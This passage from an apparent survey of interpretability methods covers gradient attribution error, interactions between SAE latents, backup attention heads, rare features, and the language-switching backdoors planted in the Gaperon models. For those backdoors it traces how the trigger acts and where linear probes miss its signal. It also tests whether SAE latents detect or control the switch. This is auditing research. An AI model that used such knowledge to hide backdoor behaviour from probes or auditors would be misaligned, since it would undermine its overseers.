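The correction reduced these small errors by a further 82 to 86 per cent. A correlation of 0.9996 leaves only 0.08 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the estimates cannot have missed any latent with one of the largest effects. This correlation is the strongest evidence that gradient scores can rank latents correctly. It was measured on latents, while most of the high error rates were measured on heads, layers and neurons before their activation functions.

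The size of the change explains the difference. Patching a head's output or the residual stream can change the activation along many directions, while patching one latent changes it along a single direction, usually by a small fraction of the vector's length. Kramár and colleagues note that smaller components are more numerous but more linear. Gradient estimates are less reliable when a latent fires very strongly or when a steering experiment pushes it far beyond its normal range.

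The result comes from one small model and one task, which Zhang and Wang chose as a case where the theory predicts low error. The totals are close to 50 for each of the 50 prompts, so they probably count some latents more than once. The test measures only each latent's effect on the final output. A latent's effect on another latent in a later layer also passes through the later SAE's encoder, where the second latent fires only if its input exceeds a threshold. Zhang and Wang leave measuring the extra error from this step to future work.

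### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error in a small demonstration on GPT-2. Errors on the same prompt tended to have the same sign, and each component's error was similar across prompts. Their method, Guided-AP, uses these regularities in two ways.

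For a single prompt, one method patches 256 components per layer to measure their effects exactly. It draws 64 of them evenly from across the range of estimated effects and adds their median error to every unchecked estimate. The other 192 are the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. The sample used for the correction must be representative, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when the median error came from the components with the largest estimates instead.

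Guided-AP estimates each component's typical error from 50 calibration prompts and uses it to correct estimates on later prompts. For factual recall in two Qwen models, this lowered the error of the average effects across prompts by 75 to 79 per cent. But for the names task in one of the models, it raised the error by 52 per cent, probably because the calibration had favoured measurements with large estimates.

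These gains are mostly in accuracy, and few come from finding missed components. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, checking only the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A neuron with a large effect but an estimate near zero would be measured exactly only if it fell in the random sample, a chance of 64 in 14,336, or about 0.4 per cent. Adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate would not raise its rank among them either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang suggest testing sparse features next.

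### Latents that are inactive on both prompts

If a latent is off on both prompts, the difference in its activation is zero, and so is its estimated effect. Exact patching would also find no effect, because it would replace zero with zero, so the estimate has no approximation error. Integrated gradients, AtP* and the curvature correction all start from the same difference, so they also give zero. Most latents are off on both prompts in any one pair.

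A latent that is equally active on both prompts also scores zero, even if the behaviour depends on it. Nanda points out that this is deliberate. Both prompts about the bag are in English and call for a name, so the comparison removes whatever detects those properties and isolates what distinguishes John from Mary. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the more general point that every score of this kind depends on a reference point, which researchers should report with the result.

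Changing the reference to zero, as Marks and colleagues do when they have only one prompt, can give a score to the latent that is active on both prompts, but a latent that is off still scores zero. The gradient alone, without multiplying by the activation, estimates the effect of making that latent slightly active, and Kramár and colleagues suggest using gradients to look for latents that would have a large effect if activated. But if the latent has to pass a threshold before it affects the output, as in the ReLU example, the gradient is zero too. The researcher then has to find a prompt on which the latent is active, or steer with it at full strength.

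## How often features act only in combination

Exact ablation avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but ablating features one at a time can still miss some that matter. When two features are both on, ablating one stops the behaviour if it needs both (an AND), but not if either is enough (an OR), because the other feature still produces it. Switching one on when both are off produces the behaviour only in the OR case, so this test misses the AND.

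How much this matters depends on how often real features combine in these ways. To find out, researchers have to change several at once.

### The additivity residual

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, propose a measure of how far the effects of SAE latents are from simply adding up. They take a group of latents that are active on a prompt. For each subset S of the group, they keep the contributions of the latents in S, remove those of the others, and record an output g(S), such as a difference in logits. They then find the additive function

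a(S) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ (summing over the latents i in S)

that comes closest to g(S) on average over the subsets. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that this function leaves unexplained:

residual = average of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S)

A residual of 0.05 means that separate effects explain 95 per cent of the variation. With two latents there are four subsets, and the best additive fits are easy to work out:

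| Latents kept | AND | Best fit | OR | Best fit | XOR | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only one | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND and OR, the fit is off by 0.25 on every subset, so the average squared error is 1/16. Dividing by the output variance, 3/16, gives a residual of 1/3. For XOR, the best fit is a constant and the residual is 1. These residuals are the Sobol interaction shares from earlier, except that the inputs are now the experimenter's choices to keep or remove each latent instead of how often the latents fire.

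The residual therefore depends on how many latents the experimenter removes. If each latent has a 75 per cent chance of being kept, the residual falls to 0.14 for AND and rises to 0.60 for OR.

Even when the residual is low, ablating latents one at a time can also miss some that affect the output. In the OR example, the best fit gives each latent a weight of 0.5 because it averages over subsets with and without the other latent. But ablating either one in the intact model has no effect, because the other is still active.

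### Sixteen latents at a time

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token position of each prompt. They tested 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitting the additive function to 256 and checking its predictions on the other 128. The behaviours were copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, choosing the right one of two names in a sentence, and comparing numbers.

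The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. Any model that is not exactly linear will give a positive residual, so the size is more informative than the sign. In the later layers of Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B used for the study's main comparisons, the median residuals were between 0.015 and 0.082, so separate effects explained 92 to 98 per cent of the variation. In the earliest layers tested, the residuals were between 0.11 and 0.32, and the top of that range is close to the value for a pure AND or OR. The effect of an early latent passes through more of the model, so it has more chances to combine with others.

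The additive function also ranked the subsets almost correctly. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised it to 0.996. But all 18 combinations used the later layers, where residuals are small. Even there, the additive function predicted the wrong direction of change from the intact model for 5 to 13 per cent of subsets, depending on the combination.

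Pairs of latents accounted for an estimated 34 to 70 per cent of the residual in the earliest layers and at least 71 per cent in the last layers. The rest came from interactions among three or more latents or from errors in the fit.

The residuals are low partly because SAE latents suit this kind of description. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same directions. This raised the residual in all 18 combinations. It rose from 0.022 to 0.120 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, but the difference was very small in two other combinations.

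The residual also grew with the number of latents. At one layer of Gemma-3-1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20 for comparing numbers, and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. A behaviour that depends on hundreds of latents could have a larger residual than any of these.

Separate effects were a much poorer guide to steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 of the latents that *CorrSteer* had selected by correlation for Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, and steered with 1,024 combinations of them. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

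| What varied | Rank correlation, separate effects | Rank correlation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 active latents, kept or removed | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| 16 steering directions, added or not | 0.587 | 0.779 |

The residual for steering was 0.64, and adding pairs reduced it to 0.39. Two differences between the experiments probably contribute. The steering directions act in 16 different layers, so the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Accuracy also jumps whenever an answer flips, while a difference in logits changes smoothly. In 4 of the exam's 14 subjects, adding pairs made the predicted order slightly worse, which could be overfitting, since there were 137 numbers to fit and 100 questions per subject.

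For someone worried about missed features, the study's main weakness is that it tested only latents among the 16 most active on a prompt, so its results don't cover latents that are inactive or weakly active there. It also fitted a separate additive function to each prompt. A latent that raises the output on one prompt and lowers it on another would look perfectly additive on both, because whatever controls the sign stays fixed within each prompt. An AND between one of the 16 latents and something outside the group would look additive for the same reason. The small residuals are therefore good evidence that strongly active latents in later layers mostly don't interact with each other on a given prompt, but they don't rule out gating across prompts.

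### What patching one component measures

Researchers can patch a component in two directions. In the names task with John and Mary, the clean prompt mentions John twice, and the altered prompt has three different names. In noising, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and insert one component's activation from the altered prompt. In denoising, they run the model on the altered prompt and insert that component's activation from the clean prompt.

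Let Y(r, c) be the output when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component has its activation from prompt c, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the altered one. Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats the denoising effect as the component's own effect. Under this definition, noising, the more common method, measures the component's own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. If the output is the AND of the component and the rest of the model, the component's own effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. If the output is their OR, the own effect is 1 and the interaction is −1, so noising measures a total effect of 0.

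The denoising effect is only partly the component's own, because it also depends on the state of the rest of the model, which is processing the altered prompt. Neither number is the component's true importance, but the difference between them shows how much that importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

For smooth models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

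where δ_M is the change in the component's activation between the prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature of the output. The interaction is small if the two prompts are very similar, and zero if the rest of the computation is linear. The correction to attribution patching also used curvature, but only along the component's own change.

They patched every attention head in several models and compared the rankings from noising and denoising:

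| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Choosing a name, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Completing a date range with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Choosing a name, with three new names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Choosing a name, with three new names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
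| Completing a date range with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

These correlations cover all 144 heads, so the low values partly reflect changes in rank among the many heads with effects near zero. But important heads changed rank too. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses to choose the name, by ablating heads both singly and in groups. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), had the largest own effect of all the heads, +2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its effect under noising was only +0.294, which ranked 12th.

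Each ranking puts a different group of heads too low:

- Noising underrates heads that other heads can replace. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by own effect but between 15th and 128th by noising. L9H6, another name mover, fell from 2nd to 142nd because its noising effect was negative (−0.473). Ranking by absolute size would have put it 9th.
- Denoising underrates heads that other heads depend on. Nine heads help the model detect that a name has appeared twice. Noising placed all nine in the top 26, but denoising kept only one of them there. The altered prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads on its own achieves almost nothing.

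Using more similar prompts does not solve the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rankings nearly agreed, but noising then left out four of the nine heads, including one that had ranked second with less similar prompts. The altered prompt still repeats a name, so the comparison no longer tests whether the model detects repetition.

Interactions between groups of heads were also large. Ablating the 26 known heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the difference when the 26 were intact and subtracted 1.08 when the 26 were ablated. Sign changes like this make a feature's average effect misleading, although this one applies to a whole group of heads and appears only under ablation.

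On the date task, the first few MLP layers showed a milder effect. Ablating layer 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Some tests of interpretability methods would not reveal these problems. Researchers often test methods on models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, because the program shows which components matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. Tracr keeps each program variable in a separate set of dimensions, so most effects are additive. A ranking method can do well on these models and still miss the heads that interact in GPT-2.

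### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use noising and denoising, the two directions of patching, to classify the connections between a model's components as belonging to AND, OR or ADDER gates. The inputs of an ADDER gate contribute separately. Noising finds all the inputs of an AND or ADDER gate but misses some or all of the inputs of an OR gate. Denoising finds all the inputs of an OR or ADDER gate but not those of an AND gate. They therefore label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

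The AND, OR and ADDER labels were checked in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result nearly follows from the definition of an OR gate, but the comparisons between one and two removals do test the labels.

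The gates also fit what was already known about the heads in the names task. OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same job, such as backups for each other, while AND gates joined heads with different jobs. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds.

The study doesn't establish what share of connections is of each kind, because the shares depend on the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections one after another, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while a method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues also scaled the noising and denoising searches to return about the same number of connections, so the number found only by noising must roughly equal the number found only by denoising. The balance between AND and OR is therefore a result of the method, and only the ADDER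 share is informative.

### Backup components

An OR gate in a trained model often takes the form of a backup component, whose effect appears or grows when another part is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts and measured each layer's importance both by how much the layer's output directly raised the predicted token's score and by how much that score fell when they ablated the layer.

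"The Hydra Effect" compares a layer's direct contribution to the predicted token's score with the drop in that score when the layer is ablated. The researchers expected ablation to give the larger number, since it also disrupts any later layers that use the ablated layer's output. For most prompts and layers, it gave the smaller one. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the predicted token, and MLP layers that had been pushing the token's score down pushed less hard. They named the first of these changes after the mythical Hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off, though the compensation was usually only partial. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

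Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find backups for a known set of components. For each candidate u, they compare the effect of ablating it before and after removing the known set P:

score(u) = size of u's effect with P removed − size of u's effect with P intact

The size is the average change in the logits over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities. A backup that does nothing in the intact model has a positive first term and a second term of zero, while an irrelevant component has zero for both. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model, such as activations, gradients and ablation effects, can be identical for a backup and an irrelevant component. When they are identical, no ranking based on those measurements can distinguish the two components.

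For a known set of k components, the score also captures every interaction between u and any of its subsets, without the need to test all 2ᵏ combinations. Computing it takes two evaluations per candidate, plus two that all candidates share.

They tested the method on the names task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The task for each score was to rank the eight backups above the other 133 heads:

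| Score | State of the name movers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | Intact | 0.60 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect | Removed | 0.76 |
| Gradient | Removed | 0.77 |
| Change in the AtP* score | Both | 0.94 |
| Change in the ablation effect | Both | 0.94 |

When Gong and colleagues compared the two states, gradient estimates did as well as exact ablations, so most of the improvement came from the comparison. GradDrop, which is meant to reveal effects that cancel out, did not reveal the backups in the intact model.

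The method needs the right starting set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage when removed as the name movers did. Starting from the 16 closest matches instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.94 also allows false alarms when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.56, compared with 0.10 for AtP*.

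The list of eight backups is uncertain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Kevin Wang and colleagues chose it with an arbitrary cut-off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that three of the eight had about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers were present. Among the others, L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and L11H2 went from lowering the difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Gong and colleagues counted changes to all output tokens, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the gap between the two names.

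A more direct test, which doesn't rely on the list, showed that the top-scoring heads carried much of the compensation. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups and 0.27 when they held random heads.

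The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score agreed with a direct measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, heads that the method added to a known circuit did more than random heads, but they did better than the next most likely heads of the same type in only five. All of these tests used attention heads, so they do not show how often SAE latents have backups.

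### Whether backups switch on or were active all along

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair after an ablation often comes from a component that was already counteracting the ablated one and now does so less, rather than from a "backup" that detects the loss and compensates for it. Earlier work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda had concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

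Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. They varied the core's activation gradually instead of deleting it:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)·Δ

Here m is the core's average activation on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. They call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the core is unchanged, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value from the partner statement.

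They then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the correct answer at each dose. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it pushes against the core's signal. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, "own" and γ are both about −0.40 on true statements. The neuron contributes −0.80 in the intact model and −0.40 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). A researcher who ablated the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might call this repair, although the neuron still opposes the correct answer, only less strongly.

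In a standard ablation, the experimenter does not choose the dose, and it varies from prompt to prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the output of attention heads in GPT-2 Small with its average value, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs for head L9H6 and 8 per cent for L9H9. The amount of apparent repair can therefore vary with the method of ablation even if the model always follows the same rule.

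Of the 81 later directions tested across the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Among these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. These counts are not estimates for the whole model, because the study selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the names task, seven of the ten heads after the name movers fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, a head already known for suppressing the token the model is about to predict, had the steepest slope, seven times the next largest.

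There is limited evidence that the responses change linearly with dose. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at two doses in between, but a curve through the same three points predicted the responses at those doses better. The responses levelled off beyond λ = −1. They did change gradually within the tested range, which is evidence against the backup staying inactive until the core's signal has nearly gone. These results come from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, so other backups may behave differently.

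Whether this matters for finding features depends on the component's effect in the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a large negative effect for L10H7 in the intact model, −1.25, which became +0.27 once they ablated the name movers. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect would find L10H7 without joint ablation, but L10H2, with an effect of 0.05 before the name movers were ablated, would still be easy to overlook. Under the straight-line rule, a counterweight whose "own" term exactly offsets γ contributes nothing at λ = 1 and something at every other dose, so ablating it in the intact model would show no effect.

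## Features that matter only under rare conditions

Changing several features at once can reveal that an effect requires them all together, or that one feature compensates when another is removed, but only on prompts where the features are active. Some features are active so rarely that a test set may contain no prompts that activate them. A ranking computed on that test set can then miss even a feature that affects the output on its own.

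### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose that a feature fires on a share q of prompts and produces the behaviour every time. The behaviour also has other causes, so its overall rate r is higher than q. Then

Cov = q − qr = q(1 − r)

Corr = √( q(1 − r) / (r(1 − q)) )

Suppose a feature is active on 0.01 per cent of prompts and, when active, always produces a behaviour that occurs on 5 per cent of all prompts. The correlation between the feature and the behaviour is only 0.04. Averaging the effect of ablation over all prompts doesn't reveal the feature's importance either, since removing it lowers the behaviour's rate only from 5 to 4.99 per cent.

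In a real sample of 10,000 random prompts, the feature has a 37 per cent chance (0.9999^10,000) of never firing, and then no score can detect it. If it fires once, it ties with about one in 20 of the irrelevant latents that also fire once, because those happen to fire on a prompt with the behaviour. Four firings, all on prompts with the behaviour, would be enough to distinguish it. Even if 16,384 irrelevant latents also fired four times each, the expected number that fired only on such prompts would be 0.1 (16,384 × 0.05⁴). For a 95 per cent chance of at least four firings, a researcher needs about 78,000 prompts.

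Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but leaves the correlation at 0.04, so any common latent with a slight real association still ranks higher. As with a rare AND, balancing the set does not solve this, because the feature accounts for only one in 500 positive prompts and its correlation is 0.03. Collecting 5,000 positive prompts for a balanced set would also require searching about 100,000 random ones.

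Rarity therefore causes three separate problems:

- The prompts may never activate the feature. The researcher then needs far more prompts or a good guess about what activates it.
- Other causes of the behaviour may dilute the feature's score. Splitting the positive prompts by subject or wording can help, because the feature may be a common cause within one group.
- The SAE may have no latent for the feature, in which case no set of prompts will reveal it in a ranking of latents.

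A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. If nothing else causes the behaviour, r equals q and the correlation is 1. Dilution is then no problem, but the ranking needs positive prompts, which only someone who has the trigger can supply. That person can find latents that respond to the trigger, if the dictionary contains them.

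### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

SAE training minimises the average error over tokens, so a latent for a rare concept reduces the loss very little. Language models show the same bias towards frequent features that Korznikov and colleagues found in artificial data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) recounts that Adly Templeton and colleagues found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary might need a billion latents to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

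Making the dictionary larger helps only slowly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs of different widths leave unexplained:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

Here W is the number of latents. They attribute the shrinking second term to features the SAE has not yet learned. That term is about 12 per cent of the variance with 16,384 latents and 3 per cent with a million. Even at 3 per cent, the SAE could still be missing rare features, because a feature active on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to the variance.

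Dictionaries can also lack a latent for a common concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for image models against human labels for birds' colours and markings. Linear probes on the original activations matched the labels much better than groups of up to three latents did.

Muhamed and colleagues propose training specialised SAEs on text about one subject. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web corpus. They then continued training a general SAE for Gemma-2B, with 16,384 latents, on the retrieved text. Compared with an SAE trained further on the whole corpus, the specialised SAE had latents that promoted more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers.

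They also changed the training loss to give more weight to the worst-reconstructed examples:

L(t) = (1/t) · log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ) ]

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i of N. The new loss approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero, and the largest single loss as t grows. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 11. The average is 1.1, but with t = 1 the new loss is 6.4, so training now strongly pushes the SAE to represent the exception. According to Muhamed and colleagues, this method captures more of the rare concepts but gives less precise control over each one.

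Researchers tested specialised sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by using them to remove gender information from a classifier that had learned to distinguish professors from nurses partly by gender. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose by 12.5 per cent. But the method needs sample text about the subject being studied, so an auditor can use it to investigate a suspected subject but not to search for an unknown trigger.

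### A backdoor that switches the language

Gaperon is a family of English–French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. After an English prompt, one phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. The French trigger works 98.9 per cent of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model, and the behaviour is easy to measure and almost absent without the trigger.

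The backdoor uses some of the same attention heads that the model normally uses to set its output language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find the ten heads that matter most for each trigger and the ten that matter most when ordinary context sets the output language. Three to six of the ten were the same, depending on the model and language, when almost none would be expected to match by chance. Lasnier and colleagues warn that methods that look for abnormal activations may therefore miss this kind of backdoor.

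Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 per cent. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words. The trigger's three words work nearly as well in most other orders, but the heads have almost no effect when the nine tokens are scrambled, so they seem to respond to whole words rather than separate tokens.

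Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer, but in layers 17 to 26 they classified the triggered prompts as English. Yet corrupting the activation at the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch to French. Someone who searched these layers for signs of French would have missed the signal. Theorists have described triggers that no efficient probe can learn to detect, but the probes that missed this one had been trained for a different purpose.

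Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies along a direction at right angles to the one the model normally uses for French. The evidence for this is weaker, because they also found no well-defined French direction in layers 16 to 29. Corrupting the last position shows where the signal is, but it removes everything the model has stored there, so it can't identify which direction carries the signal.

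### Latents that detect the trigger and latents that control the switch

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models using three mixtures of text. A trigger appeared in about 0.02 per cent of the examples in the ordinary mixture, about 1 per cent in an enriched one and none in the third. This varies how rare the trigger is in the SAE's training data without changing the model.

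They ranked latents by F1. The positive cases were the last tokens of the triggers in 5,000 prompts, and the negative cases were tokens from translation requests and about 100 million tokens of ordinary training text. They then tested up to ten of the top latents from each SAE on 100 English prompts, in two ways:

- For ablation, they added the trigger, replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and set the selected latents to zero. They counted a test only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the reconstruction alone.
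- For steering, they left out the trigger and added one latent's direction at a time, at four strengths.

With so many negative cases, F1 strongly favours latents that respond only to the trigger. A latent that fired on every triggered prompt and on one ordinary token in 10,000 would have about 10,000 false positives and an F1 of 0.5. A latent that the model also uses for everyday French would score much lower, even though the trigger works partly through the everyday language heads.

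Adding trigger text to the SAE's training data greatly improved detection. At layer 15 of the 8B model, using Antoun and colleagues' main type of SAE, the F1 of the median SAE's best latent rose from 0.32 to 1.00 for the French trigger and from 0.70 to 1.00 for the German one. At layer 26, the best F1 across all SAEs of this type rose from 0.30 to 0.87 for French and from 0.27 to 0.74 for German, and a second type of SAE reached 0.96 for both languages. Layer 26 is within the range of layers where the language probes had classified the French trigger as English.

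A latent with a high F1 did not necessarily control the switch. With the ordinary mixture, the best latents at layer 15 detected the two triggers equally well (F1 of 0.946 for each), but the best steering result was 95 per cent for French and only 7 per cent for German. These are the best results from many SAEs, so the French latent with the highest F1 may not be the one that steered best. The German result is clearer because none of the German latents tested did better than 7 per cent.

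The following comparison avoids this problem, because each row comes from a single SAE. All six analyses are for layer 15 of the 8B model and the enriched mixture:

| Activation the SAE was trained on | Trigger | F1 of the top latent | Best steering result | Target language before ablation | Target language after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
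| Attention output | German | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| MLP output | French | 1.000 | 1% | 99% | 98% |
| MLP output | German | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| Residual stream | French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream | German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

The attention and MLP latents detect the trigger perfectly, but they do not control the behavior it triggers. Based on the circuit study, the likely reason is that the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7, so removing what a single later component adds leaves most of the signal in place.

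In the residual-stream SAE, the same latent ranked first for both triggers, so whether the model switches to French or German must depend on something else. Such sharing was common in the 8B model, where 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare had at least one latent with an F1 of 0.8 or more for both triggers. The smaller 1B model had no such latent in 10 layers.

The ordinary mixture also gives evidence of misses. The next table shows the highest F1 of any latent in each group of SAEs and the largest fall in the rate of switching, in percentage points, after ablation of the top latents:

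| Model and layer | French: best F1 | French: largest fall | German: best F1 | German: largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 8 | 0.87 | 5 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 1B, layer 12 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.25 | 86 |
| 8B, layer 15 | 0.95 | 38 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 8B, layer 26 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.27 | 62 |

For German, ablating latents had almost no effect in the layers with the best detectors but a large effect in the layers with poor ones. Ablating a single latent lowered the rate of German by 60 points at layer 12 of the 1B model and by 57 points at layer 26 of the 8B model. Neither latent can have had an F1 above 0.27, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have excluded both. Antoun and colleagues found them because they tested the top ten latents in each SAE as long as F1 was above 0.05. They did not test lower-ranked latents, so the number of influential latents missed is unknown. The French results do not show this reversal.

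Gradient scores could also mislead. Antoun and colleagues tested three latents for French at layer 31, the last layer. On 68 to 92 per cent of prompts, these latents ranked among the 20 with the largest estimated effects. But steering with any of them produced French at most 3 per cent of the time, and ablating all three raised the rate of French from 71 to 77 per cent. The gradient scores estimated the effect on the next token, while the interventions were judged by the language of the whole continuation. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these latents reflect a choice of language the model has already made.

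### Dictionaries that never saw the trigger

The SAEs trained without any triggered text better match the situation of an auditor who does not know the trigger. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they still contained good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. A dictionary can therefore have a latent that responds to a trigger absent from its training data, perhaps because the latent also represents something more common.

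Steering worked even better. One residual-stream latent produced French on 91 per cent of prompts, and another produced German on 93 per cent. The German result is surprising, because the best German latent from the ordinary mixture at this layer had reached only 7 per cent. Antoun and colleagues attribute the weak German steering to the models' training text, less than 1 per cent of which was German. That can't be the whole explanation if a single direction can make the model write German almost every time. The SAEs trained on triggered text may have lacked this direction, or it may have ranked too low on F1 for Antoun and colleagues to test it.

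These two SAEs did not preserve the backdoor, though. When their reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the trigger produced French only 16 per cent of the time and never produced German, so ablation could not show whether the backdoor uses the same latents. Some reconstructions at layer 26 preserved the backdoor, and ablating the selected latents then lowered the rate of French from 75 to 39 per cent and German from 92 to 39 per cent, although the best F1 for French was only 0.17.

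These dictionaries were trained without knowledge of the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to rank the latents and choose which ones to test. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have the same dictionary but couldn't compute F1, and would have to find the language latents another way, such as by steering with each latent in turn.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

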